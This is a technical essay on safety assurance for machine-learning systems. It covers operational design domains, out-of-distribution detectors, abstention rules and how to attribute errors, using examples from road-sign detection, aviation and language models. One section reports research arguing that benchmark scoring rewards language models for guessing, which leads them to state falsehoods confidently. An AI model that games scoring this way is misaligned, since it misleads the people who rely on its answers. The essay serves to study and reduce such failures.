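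*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, much like the foreign sign that our detector reported as "no sign". A second car might fail to recognise a European sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the model never learned that sign. This error is plainly a failure, because the sign is inside the domain and the developers promised that the car would handle it and had examples to train on.

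The hardest example is a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. An error on this sign is a failure, because the developer promised that the model would handle every sign in the written domain and was responsible for collecting data to match. The shortage of images could well explain the error, but nobody told the driver which signs had few training images.

Unfamiliar inputs of this kind are common even when the data come from the right roads. If a sign appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, a random sample of 12,000 images has a 30% chance of not containing it. The developer has to search for such signs, or exclude them from the operational domain in writing and ensure that the car never has to read them. A model sometimes handles an unfamiliar sign correctly anyway, which engineers call generalisation, but one success is weak evidence that it will handle the next one.

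A developer also cannot excuse an error by saying that the model is unreliable on that input. Dario and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. By that definition, every error is out of scope, so a developer who blames an error on an out-of-scope input is only repeating that the model was wrong.

### Aviation's categories of data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes domains by the data that a model can encounter. Its example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound) at which an aircraft should work.

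Engineers assign part of this envelope to a component that helps during take-off. The component contains a learned model and the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. It should handle speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Too little data exists on take-offs below sea level, so the model's domain starts at 0 feet. A take-off at −500 feet is inside the component's domain but outside the model's. The component has to detect this and use an alternative function. If it passes the input to the model and the model's output is wrong, the component has failed, even though the model was not required to handle that altitude.

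Relative to the model's domain, the categories are:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Data that a processing error has moved inside | The same point, recorded as 2,000 feet |
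| Novelty | Data that looks permitted because the domain lacks a parameter | A take-off in warmer air than the training data covered |

Some combinations of speed and altitude can't occur. No airport has a runway at 15,000 feet, so an aircraft can't be at Mach 0 at that altitude, and Kaakai and colleagues leave that combination out of the domain. Separate ranges for speed and altitude would have included it.

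These categories help to locate a mistake. The model has to be correct at edges and feasible corners, so an error there is a failure of the model. With an inlier, the model may respond correctly to a reading of 2,000 feet while the aircraft is at 20,000 feet. The fault is then in the data processing, and comparing the altitude with an independent source could reveal it. Novelty is harder to detect because both of the model's inputs look normal. The speed of sound rises with temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air, and the model may respond as if the aircraft were in a different situation. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if engineers could detect this problem in flight, they would already have made temperature a parameter.

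Applying the categories still requires deciding what the system is for. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The same data point at Mach 0.45 is a genuine outlier if the developers meant to leave out cargo aircraft, but if they forgot them, a requirement is missing and the limit should rise to 0.5.

Dario and colleagues report that a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines an operational design domain for the machine-learning component itself. They say the agency also recommends collecting training data that represent the domain and stresses the need to detect inputs unlike those data. Kaakai, Pai and colleagues wrote their categories as reference terms for the draft aviation guidance ARP6983/ED-324.

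### Human eyesight as the boundary

Sensors measure altitude and speed, but the degree to which frost has degraded an image has no obvious scale. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) built such a scale and used people to decide where to set the limit. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect human recognition, it shouldn't affect the model's.

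They measure the visual change between an original image x and an altered image x′ as

Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. They set Δ to zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. Using this scale, they find the limit for each kind of degradation in three steps:

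1. Alter photographs by varying amounts, for example by adding frost, blur or noise.
2. Show people the originals and the altered versions for a fifth of a second each, and ask whether the image contains a car. Nobody sees two versions of the same photograph.
3. Sort the answers by Δ and find the point at which people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount.

About 2,000 people took part. For each of eight degradations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of images and collected five answers per image. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a Δ of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those they gave for the original images up to a Δ of 0.91.

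These limits lead to two requirements. The model's accuracy on images altered within the limit must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers must also stay the same about as often as they do for barely altered images. The consistency requirement needs no reference answer, so it is useful when annotators disagree, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also satisfies it.

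None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the shortfall was sometimes tiny. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, adding noise reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 99.1%. The test is also stricter for models than for people. A model passes only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy has not fallen at all, so a model whose accuracy was truly unchanged would fail about 95% of the time. People count as unaffected until their decline becomes statistically significant. It would be fairer to allow both the same small drop in accuracy.

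The limits apply only to the task people did and the kind of image they saw. On a set of much smaller, blurrier photographs, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A manufacturer that changes its camera may therefore have to repeat the experiment. A driver can watch an approaching sign for several seconds, so limits based on what people recognized in a fifth of a second may be too lenient.

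The experiment also pools people's answers, although one person may recognise a car through frost when another cannot. Someone has to decide whether to base the boundary on average eyesight or the best, just as someone has to decide whose labels count.

Limits based on what people find hard may also be wrong for a model. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn against assuming that fog and rain are as hard for a model as they are for people. They show a network labelling street art on a building as a bus, a mistake few people would make. They would rather probe the trained model to map where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Such a map could help us learn how reliable a model is, but it cannot determine what the model ought to handle.

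A machine may need to see better than people do, because many people miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Railway engineers face the same problem when they use drivers as the standard. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses measuring how often drivers make errors and how far away they notice obstacles. A driverless train that matched those figures might still detect some obstacles too late to stop.

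Human eyesight therefore works better as a minimum standard than as the edge of the domain. If snow covers so much of a sign that people can't identify it, Hu and colleagues' requirement no longer applies. But the written domain may still include snow, and the car still has to approach the junction safely.

### Vague limits, gradual exits and new objects

Even a numerical limit can be vague. Suppose a two-minute cloudburst falls at 60 mm per hour in an otherwise dry hour. The hourly average is only 2 mm per hour, within the limit of 10, but the average over those two minutes is six times the limit. If the car misreads a sign during the cloudburst, whether it was inside its domain depends on the averaging period, which the table doesn't specify. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a British guide to applying ISO 34503, includes examples of how to describe rainfall over space and time.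 Whoever writes the table should set the averaging period before any accident, when nobody knows whom the choice will favour.

Rain can also get gradually heavier until the car leaves its domain mid-journey. According to Khastgir, as the limit approaches the car can switch to a reduced mode of operation, ask the driver to take over or begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a stable stop. All of these take time. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds, and it still has to read signs along the way.

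The detector therefore has to stay reliable somewhat beyond the conditions in which the car may drive normally. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's domain to be larger than the system's to provide robustness. If the developer has specified this wider domain, an error within it is a failure of the detector. If not, the specification is incomplete, because the fallback manoeuvre depends on the detector working in conditions where nobody required it to.

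New kinds of object can appear without any change in the weather or the road. The table lists cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, so under a restrictive reading, a person on an electric scooter is outside the domain. The car can still encounter one, and it can't respond to leaving its domain until it has noticed the scooter. It therefore still needs to detect scooters, even though the exclusion seemed to remove that requirement.

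A broader category would be better. ISO defines a vulnerable road user as a "non-protected road user" and gives examples such as cyclists and horse riders. This term also covers people on machines that nobody has invented yet. The car doesn't have to identify the machine, but it has to avoid the rider, and hitting one is a failure even if no such machine existed when the developers collected their data. Testers can't photograph future vehicles, but they can try other unusual objects, such as the plastic bags, fake speed bumps and banners with pictures of people that Li and colleagues suggest.

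### General-purpose language models

The developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable table of permitted conditions. People bring such models tax questions, faulty code and half-finished poems, and they find new uses after release. Three other descriptions partly replace the table. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider offers the system. Under the European Union's AI Act, it is determined from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A usage policy lists what users may not do, such as develop weapons. A system card describes a model and reports how its developer tested it.

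A usage policy works like the exclusions in a permissive domain, but it mostly excludes uses because they are harmful, not because the model is bad at them, so a model may answer a forbidden question accurately and get a permitted one wrong. A system card provides evidence about reliability, but only for what the developer tested. A good score on legal questions in English is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly about housing law in Wales.

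Suppose a tenant asks, in Welsh, how much notice a landlord in Cardiff must give, and the model states the rule for England. The usage policy allows the question, the provider advertises help with everyday problems, and the system card doesn't mention Welsh law. The answer should count as a failure because the provider offered general help and didn't exclude questions like this one. ISO similarly defines the domain of fully automated cars as unlimited. The answer should still count as a failure if the provider gives a general warning that the model can make mistakes, because that warning applies to every question and doesn't put any of them out of domain.

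A company that builds a narrower product on the model can define a real operational domain. A housing charity might limit its assistant to tenancies in Wales, in Welsh or English, and exclude court proceedings. Topic and language are usually easier to recognise in a message than rainfall is in a photograph. But tenants in Cardiff and Edinburgh can type the same question, so the assistant has to ask where they live before it can tell whether it should answer.

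## When the correct response is to withhold an answer

The housing assistant that asks a tenant where they live has responded correctly without answering the question. The road-sign detector in the opening example needed a similar option. It reported "no sign" for all three images, and a car that receives that answer drives on. A better specification would have required the detector to report that it could not identify the half-covered sign and did not recognize the foreign one.

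Abstention can mean reporting "cannot tell", asking a question or handing the case to someone else. A car can use the same fallbacks as when it leaves its operational domain, such as asking the driver to take over. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) adds the option of switching to a less effective algorithm with proven safety. The consequences of these options differ greatly. Answering a question takes the tenant a few seconds, while a sudden handover to an inattentive driver could cause an accident.

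If a specification requires a model to abstain on an input, answering is a failure even if the answer is right. Suppose an image of a snow-covered sign fits a stop sign and a no-entry sign equally well. The detector reports "stop", and someone then brushes off the snow and finds a stop sign. The detector was right by luck, because it would have reported "stop" for the no-entry sign too. Needless abstention is also a failure, because a detector that reports "cannot tell" for every image is useless even though it never misreads a sign.

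### Chow's rule

To decide whether an answer is worth the risk, we can compare the average cost of answering with the cost of abstaining. C. K. Chow worked on this problem in 1957 and 1970, in papers that Agrawala (1977) reprints in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Let p be the probability of the most likely label, E the cost of an error and A the cost of abstaining, and let a correct answer cost nothing. Answering costs (1 − p)E on average. It is therefore at least as good as abstaining when

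(1 − p)E ≤ A, or p ≥ 1 − A/E.

If the penalty is 2 for abstaining and 20 for an error, the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. At a probability of 0.6, the average penalty for answering would be 8, four times the penalty for abstaining. At 0.95, it would be 1. If the system can ask a question instead, with a penalty of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.99. With only two possible labels, the top probability is always at least one half, so abstaining is never better than answering if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

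*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule for any number of labels, with the penalty for abstaining written as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The system doesn't need exact probabilities to apply it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the fraction is 0.2, the system only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

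The rule works well for ambiguous inputs. A detector trained on many snow-covered signs can learn that 60% of the signs that look like this one are stop signs. Its probability of 0.6 is then correct for such images, and no other model could do better with the same photograph. The rule makes the detector abstain, as it should.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, however. Suppose that when the detector gives "stop" a probability of 0.92, the sign is a stop sign only 80% of the time. Under the rule, the detector answers, with an average loss of 4, when abstaining would have a loss of 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. The developer could raise the threshold for "stop" without changing the one for "no entry".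 But to discover that the 0.92 is too high, the developer needs labelled images like those the detector will process on the road.

### Why the rule breaks on unfamiliar inputs

Nobody has such images for a sign the developers never thought of. The detector's probabilities also add up to 1 over the labels it was trained on, so it can't assign any probability to anything else. Suppose a detector was trained only on stop signs and no-entry signs. It receives an image that has a 9% chance of showing a stop sign, a 1% chance of showing a no-entry sign and a 90% chance of showing a sign missing from the training data. If the detector has learned the relative chances of the two signs perfectly, it gives "stop" a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. That reaches the threshold, so the detector answers "stop" and is wrong 91% of the time.

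Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) that this can happen whatever threshold the developer picks. In their example, all the known labels are equally likely. The model's top probability then stays the same whether the chance of an unknown label is 1% or 99%, so it contains no information about whether to abstain. High confidence can even be a bad sign, because if the true chance of a stop sign stays at 9%, the model's probability for "stop" rises as the chance of an unknown sign grows.

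A network can be almost certain about inputs unlike anything it was trained on, and then an option to abstain when confidence is low does not help. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies this problem in a common type of neural network, which divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes its scores by a linear formula within each. If we keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the scores of two labels normally grows in proportion to the input. With only two labels, a gap of 1 gives the leading label a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995.

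The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding an extra class can prevent a network from becoming arbitrarily confident far from its training data. But a foreign road sign is not far from the training data in this sense. It is a painted metal plate on a pole, like the signs the detector was trained on, and the detector may well confuse it with one of them.

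Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule that a system should follow if both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs can occur. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let g(x) be how many times more common the input x is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. If any wrong answer costs 20 and any abstention costs 2, the system should abstain when

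20(1 − p) + (20 − 2) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > 2.

Without the second term, this is Chow's rule. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector gives "stop" a probability of 0.98, the first term is only 0.4, but the detector should still abstain if g(x) is above about 9. Calculating g(x) requires knowing how often each image occurs among unfamiliar inputs, and developers rarely have a representative collection of such inputs.

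### How out-of-distribution detectors work

Developers therefore use a substitute. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unusual it seems compared with the training data and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. It may measure something simple about the image, such as its brightness. Many detectors instead use the model's features, which are the numbers that its internal layers compute from the image. One common method calculates the average features μ_c of the training images for each label c, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features usually vary. An image with features e gets the score

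min over c of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ,

which is the squared distance to the nearest average, adjusted for the usual variation. Other detectors use the model's output. The simplest of these rejects an image when the top probability is low, which is Chow's rule under another name.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither the features nor the output of an ordinary classifier can reliably reveal an unfamiliar input. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. A method based on distances between features scored a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

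Methods based on a model's output are poor at distinguishing ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used for training, show several objects, so more than one label fits. Models give uncertain outputs for these photographs even though they come from the same source as the training data. Output-based methods told them apart from unfamiliar photographs only about 60% of the time. Such a detector could easily reject the half-covered sign as unfamiliar and accept the foreign one. When Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, output-based methods also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

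One way to teach a model to withhold an answer is to train it with an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a model that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Another way is to train the model to be unsure about a varied set of unfamiliar images. In their test, this lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the model should have handled.

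This criticism applies most strongly to detectors that rely only on a model trained to distinguish known labels, and much less to a system with separate evidence, such as a satellite position showing that the car is in another country.

### What counts as a detector's mistake

An out-of-distribution detector can do its job perfectly and still let errors through. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a detector by whether it rejects the inputs on which the model errs. The two targets disagree in two of the four possible cases:

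| Input | Model's answer | Response if the target is unfamiliarity | Response if the target is model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Familiar | Wrong | Accept | Reject |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Reject | Accept |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Reject | Reject |

To test whether detecting unfamiliar images also catches a model's errors, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most of the tests, because the model had also misclassified familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and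 it also rejected many correct answers. Six real detectors ranked differently when they were judged on catching the model's errors than when they were judged on catching unfamiliar images.

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) describes a detector that could warn that a car had left familiar conditions but not which of the model's outputs were wrong. Sämann and Gross trained the model on 2,392 simulated street scenes at dawn and added a part that tries to redraw each image from the model's features, which it does less accurately for unfamiliar scenes. For single images, the redrawing scores for dawn overlapped with those for other seasons, weather and times of day. Averages over 50 images separated them perfectly, but the detector needed ten seconds of images to give a warning. The model was also much less accurate on the unfamiliar scenes as a group,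 but an image's redrawing score did not predict how accurate the model was on that image.

Model error is the better target for preventing accidents, but it can count correct abstentions as mistakes. If 60% of signs that look like the half-covered one are stop signs, a detector that makes the system abstain on all of them is following Chow's rule. Judged by model error, the detector is wrong in the 60% of cases where "stop" would have been right, even though it could not identify those cases without information about what was under the snow.

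Penalties for wrong answers and rejections give a fairer measure. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used was right on 94% of ordinary test images and on 80% of the same images after brightening by a factor of 2. If the penalty is 2 for rejecting an image and 20 for a wrong answer, answering all the brightened images would give an average penalty of about 3.9, compared with 2 for rejecting them all. Rejecting them all is better, even though most of the answers would have been right, unless a detector can pick out the wrong ones. For the ordinary images, answering is better because the average penalty is only about 1.3.

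### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of detector, along with a check of the operational domain, on their runway-finding model. They use the term monitor for anything that checks a model's inputs or outputs while it is running. The 6,410 training images showed 22 runways, and the test images showed 79 others. Three monitors worked in sequence:

1. The position monitor rejected an image if the aircraft's position or angle was outside the permitted cone of approach paths. The experiment assumed that other sensors would supply this information.
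2. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
3. The model monitor examined numbers from inside the model. It rejected a detection if they were outside the ranges that had accompanied correct detections in training.

The table gives the results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of rejected images on which the model was wrong.

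| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, since together they catch almost half of the model's errors, about twice as many as any one alone. But they also reject 40.8% of all images. The errors they catch make up 9.7% of all images, not much more than the 8.2% that rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught. The model is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accept, compared with 20.2% without them. Only the model monitor does clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct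 outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

The position monitor should be judged by a different standard. It is meant to enforce the written limit, so rejecting a correct output outside the cone is not a mistake. Those outputs account for about half of the 31.1%. The other half comes from inside the cone, where the system was supposed to work.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with fog, blur, brightness and noise, at three strengths each. Even with the mildest noise, the image monitor caught every error only by rejecting almost every image, including the 68% that the model had read correctly. With a medium-strength frosted blur, the model misread 38.6% of images, and the image monitor caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points. The model monitor did worst under the strongest noise, when the model misread 81.6% of images and the monitor caught 4.7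 of those percentage points. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model's internal numbers, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too.

### How much out-of-scope use a developer can show it catches

These results come from five kinds of damage that the researchers chose, but a manufacturer has to argue that its car is safe in conditions nobody has listed. Kläs and colleagues work through the arithmetic for a stop-sign detector meant for public roads in Germany. The target is for the detector to miss fewer than 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning. If the car never left its intended conditions, the developer could show with 99.99% confidence that the detector meets this target by testing it on 100,000 images of stop signs and finding fewer than 149 misses.

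The detector will sometimes be used outside those conditions, because drivers cross borders and authorities redesign signs. In the example, Kläs and colleagues put this at 0.05% of use. They assume that the detector always fails there, since nobody can test it on a fair sample of everything outside its scope. Out-of-scope use therefore takes up a quarter of the 0.2% allowance, leaving the rest for errors on German signs.

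Detecting such use would recover part of the allowance. Suppose that half of it happens outside Germany, and that a check of the car's satellite position catches 99% of those cases. The share of out-of-scope use that the developer can show it detects is

0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

The undetected remainder is 0.505 × 0.05%, or about 0.025% of all use, so with the check, out-of-scope use takes up roughly half as much of the allowance as before.

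The other half of out-of-scope use consists of situations such as a redesigned stop sign on a German street. An out-of-distribution detector might catch many of them, but Kläs and colleagues know of no reasonable way to justify a figure for how many. The developer has plenty of in-scope images and can measure how often the detector rejects them by mistake. Measuring how often it catches out-of-scope images would require a representative sample of them, and no such sample exists. A test on Chinese signs would measure only how well the detector catches Chinese signs. Experiments by Li and colleagues give a reason not to extend such a result to other images, because the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence, but they don't count any benefit from them in the calculation.

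The 0.495 is only as reliable as the 99% and the 50% used to calculate it. A developer can test the 99% by driving cars across the border. The 50% is harder to support because the developer must estimate all out-of-scope use, including kinds that nobody has foreseen. If unforeseen kinds turned out to be common, border crossings would make up less than half of out-of-scope use, and the developer would have overstated the share detected.

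### Language models and the reward for guessing

A language model can abstain by writing that it does not know, but many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such scoring is one reason models state falsehoods confidently, since developers train and select models to do well on these tests.

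They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so it beats abstaining when

p > k/(k + 1).

With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. This is Chow's rule again, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 points less, the same ratio as losses of 2 and 20.

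Figures in OpenAI's summary of the paper show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. If an error loses nine points, both do far worse than a model that always abstains, which scores zero.

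*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when nobody could answer a question from the text, rather than when an answer exists but the model does not know it. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, questions whose answers nobody knows, and mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed necessary information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. Carefully written instructions helped but did not solve the problem. These figures describe models from 2025, which developers have since replaced.

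A mathematics problem with a missing number resembles the half-covered sign, except that the person who asked can often supply what is missing. When they can, asking for it is better than replying "I don't know". The housing assistant could also give the notice periods for Wales and Scotland and let the tenant pick. This is more useful than only asking a question if there are just two possibilities, but a test that accepts only a single answer or a refusal might mark it wrong. The specification therefore has to define both when the assistant should abstain and which replies count as abstaining.

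## Assigning an error to the model, the specification or the domain boundary

Before fixing an error, an investigator has to decide whether it belongs to the model, the specification or the domain boundary. The road-sign detector reported "no sign" for a clear stop sign, a half-covered sign and a foreign sign. Retraining the model might fix the first error. It won't fix the second if the detector has no way to report "cannot tell", and it is the wrong fix for the third if the car should have stopped using the detector at the border.

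Five questions can determine whether to assign an error to the model, the specification or the domain boundary. Most of the possible results are named with terms from ISO 21448, but the order of the questions does not come from that standard.

1. Was the car inside its written domain? If it was outside, skip to question 4.
2. Did the specification settle the correct output? If it did and the detector produced something else, the result is a performance insufficiency. If the detector produced what the specification required, it has not failed.
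3. If the specification left the answer open, would competent people agree on it, given the same input? If they would, the specification should have covered the case, and the result is an insufficiency of specification. If they would not, the detector should have withheld an answer. A definite answer is then a performance insufficiency if the specification required abstention, and an insufficiency of specification if it didn't.
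4. If the car was outside its domain, did the specification require it to notice? If so, and the car carried on as normal, the result is a missed domain exit.
5. If nothing required the car to notice, could its maker reasonably have foreseen such use? If so, the missing requirement is an insufficiency of specification, even if the driver also misused the car. If not, the system has not failed, although the driver may have misused it.

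The first question is about the conditions around the car, because grease on the lens can produce the same image as permitted rain. For the third question, the people must see only what the detector received, because someone who has brushed the snow off the sign is judging a different input.

The questions also apply to other kinds of model. The hidden tests for the programming task required the name "get_annotation", but the description didn't specify a name and competent programmers would have chosen different ones, so the specification was at fault. For the joke about a religious ritual, the people who run the website have to write a rule before they can call either label an error.

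### Trying the questions on known cases

In one of ISO's examples, a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. If the sign is on a road inside the domain and drivers who know it would agree on its meaning, then under question 3 the error is an insufficiency of specification, which is also how ISO classifies it.

The cruise control that follows too closely because its specification of the gap is incomplete is a harder case. If the car keeps exactly the specified gap, there is no failure under Question 2. But ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification, and ISO is right, since the car is dangerously close to the one in front. We therefore need to add to Question 2 that the specification is at fault if the required output was itself unsafe.

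ISO's examples of misuse bear on the last two questions. In one, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. In another, a driver activates a system outside the domain described in the user manual. ISO calls the second act direct misuse whether or not the car has a component that could have prevented it, so calling an act misuse doesn't settle whether the maker should have prevented it. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO notes can come from overconfidence in the system. It excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, and it doesn't count intentional alterations as foreseeable misuse. A maker would have to consider drivers who forget that the system stops at the border, but not someone who rewires the car to disable its border check.

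Sometimes the car itself leads the driver to use a feature outside its domain. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. The car mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, they gave this event no special safety requirement, on the grounds that the driver was responsible for using the feature inside its domain. Under ISO 21448, they rated the possible injuries as severe and concluded that the risk needed further assessment.

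If the specification requires the car to check its location, the error is a missed domain exit under question 4. That seems fairer than treating the driver's acceptance as misuse, because the driver had reason to trust the offer. ISO's definitions have no separate term for a missed exit, but it would count as a performance insufficiency of the part that should have detected it.

Abbaspour and colleagues also draft requirements for detecting when a car has left its domain. The car must calculate its confidence that it is inside the domain at least five times a second. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the car must start alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds. The check must also be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five calculations a second, the car makes 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification,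 the 99% requirement allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows only one. The requirements are only a proof of concept, but an investigator would need to know what counts as one classification before deciding whether a car had met them.

### From a root cause to hazardous behaviour

A result such as "performance insufficiency" doesn't identify what went wrong during development. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the two older standards to help identify the cause. It covers undesired behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors and output insufficiencies in AI elements. A random hardware error might occur when a damaged memory chip corrupts one of the detector's internal numbers. A bug that crops every image too tightly is a systematic error. An output insufficiency can occur when the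 chip and the code both work, but training has left the model poor at reading snowy signs.

For insufficiencies, ISO/PAS 8800 proposes a causal model that traces them to their root causes. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* illustrates it with an animal on the road:

1. The specification fails to ask for images of this kind of animal, so the training data contain none.
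2. The trained model cannot recognise the animal.
3. The animal appears on the road, which is the triggering condition.
4. The model misses it or takes it for something else.
5. The car may hit the animal.

UL Solutions treats this as an insufficiency of specification, even though the model made the visible error. If the specification had listed the animal but the people collecting the images had forgotten it, the error would be a performance insufficiency. The training data, the model and the collision could be identical in both cases, so an investigator could not tell the cases apart by examining the model. The investigator would need the specification and the records of how the team collected its data.

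An error in a model's output does not always cause the wider system to fail. In Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a safety-related failure occurs only if the software that receives the model's output does not compensate enough for the error. Burton traces the model insufficiency behind the error to causes such as limited training data, the model's design, or developers' incomplete knowledge of the conditions in which it will operate.

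The model is also only part of an AI system, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as an item or element that uses one or more AI models (quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?*, 2025). The detector's AI system could include software that rejects dark images before they reach the model. If that software wrongly rejects a clear image of a stop sign, the AI system has failed, but the model never received the image.

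Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide written for BSI, applies the standard to a stop-sign detector for UK roads. Engineers set an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, then derive requirements for the component. The component must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres, and locate it to within 1.2 metres. From these requirements, the engineers derive a minimum score of 0.90 for the model on a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and location errors. The model must maintain this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and on signs that are up to 50% obscured.

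Our half-covered sign would be at that limit. But a model can reach an average of 0.90 and still be wrong about one sign, and the requirement doesn't specify an answer for signs nobody can read. The list of weather conditions, which Hawkins calls simplified, also omits snow, so an investigator would have to decide whether snow on a sign counts as bad weather or as obscuration.

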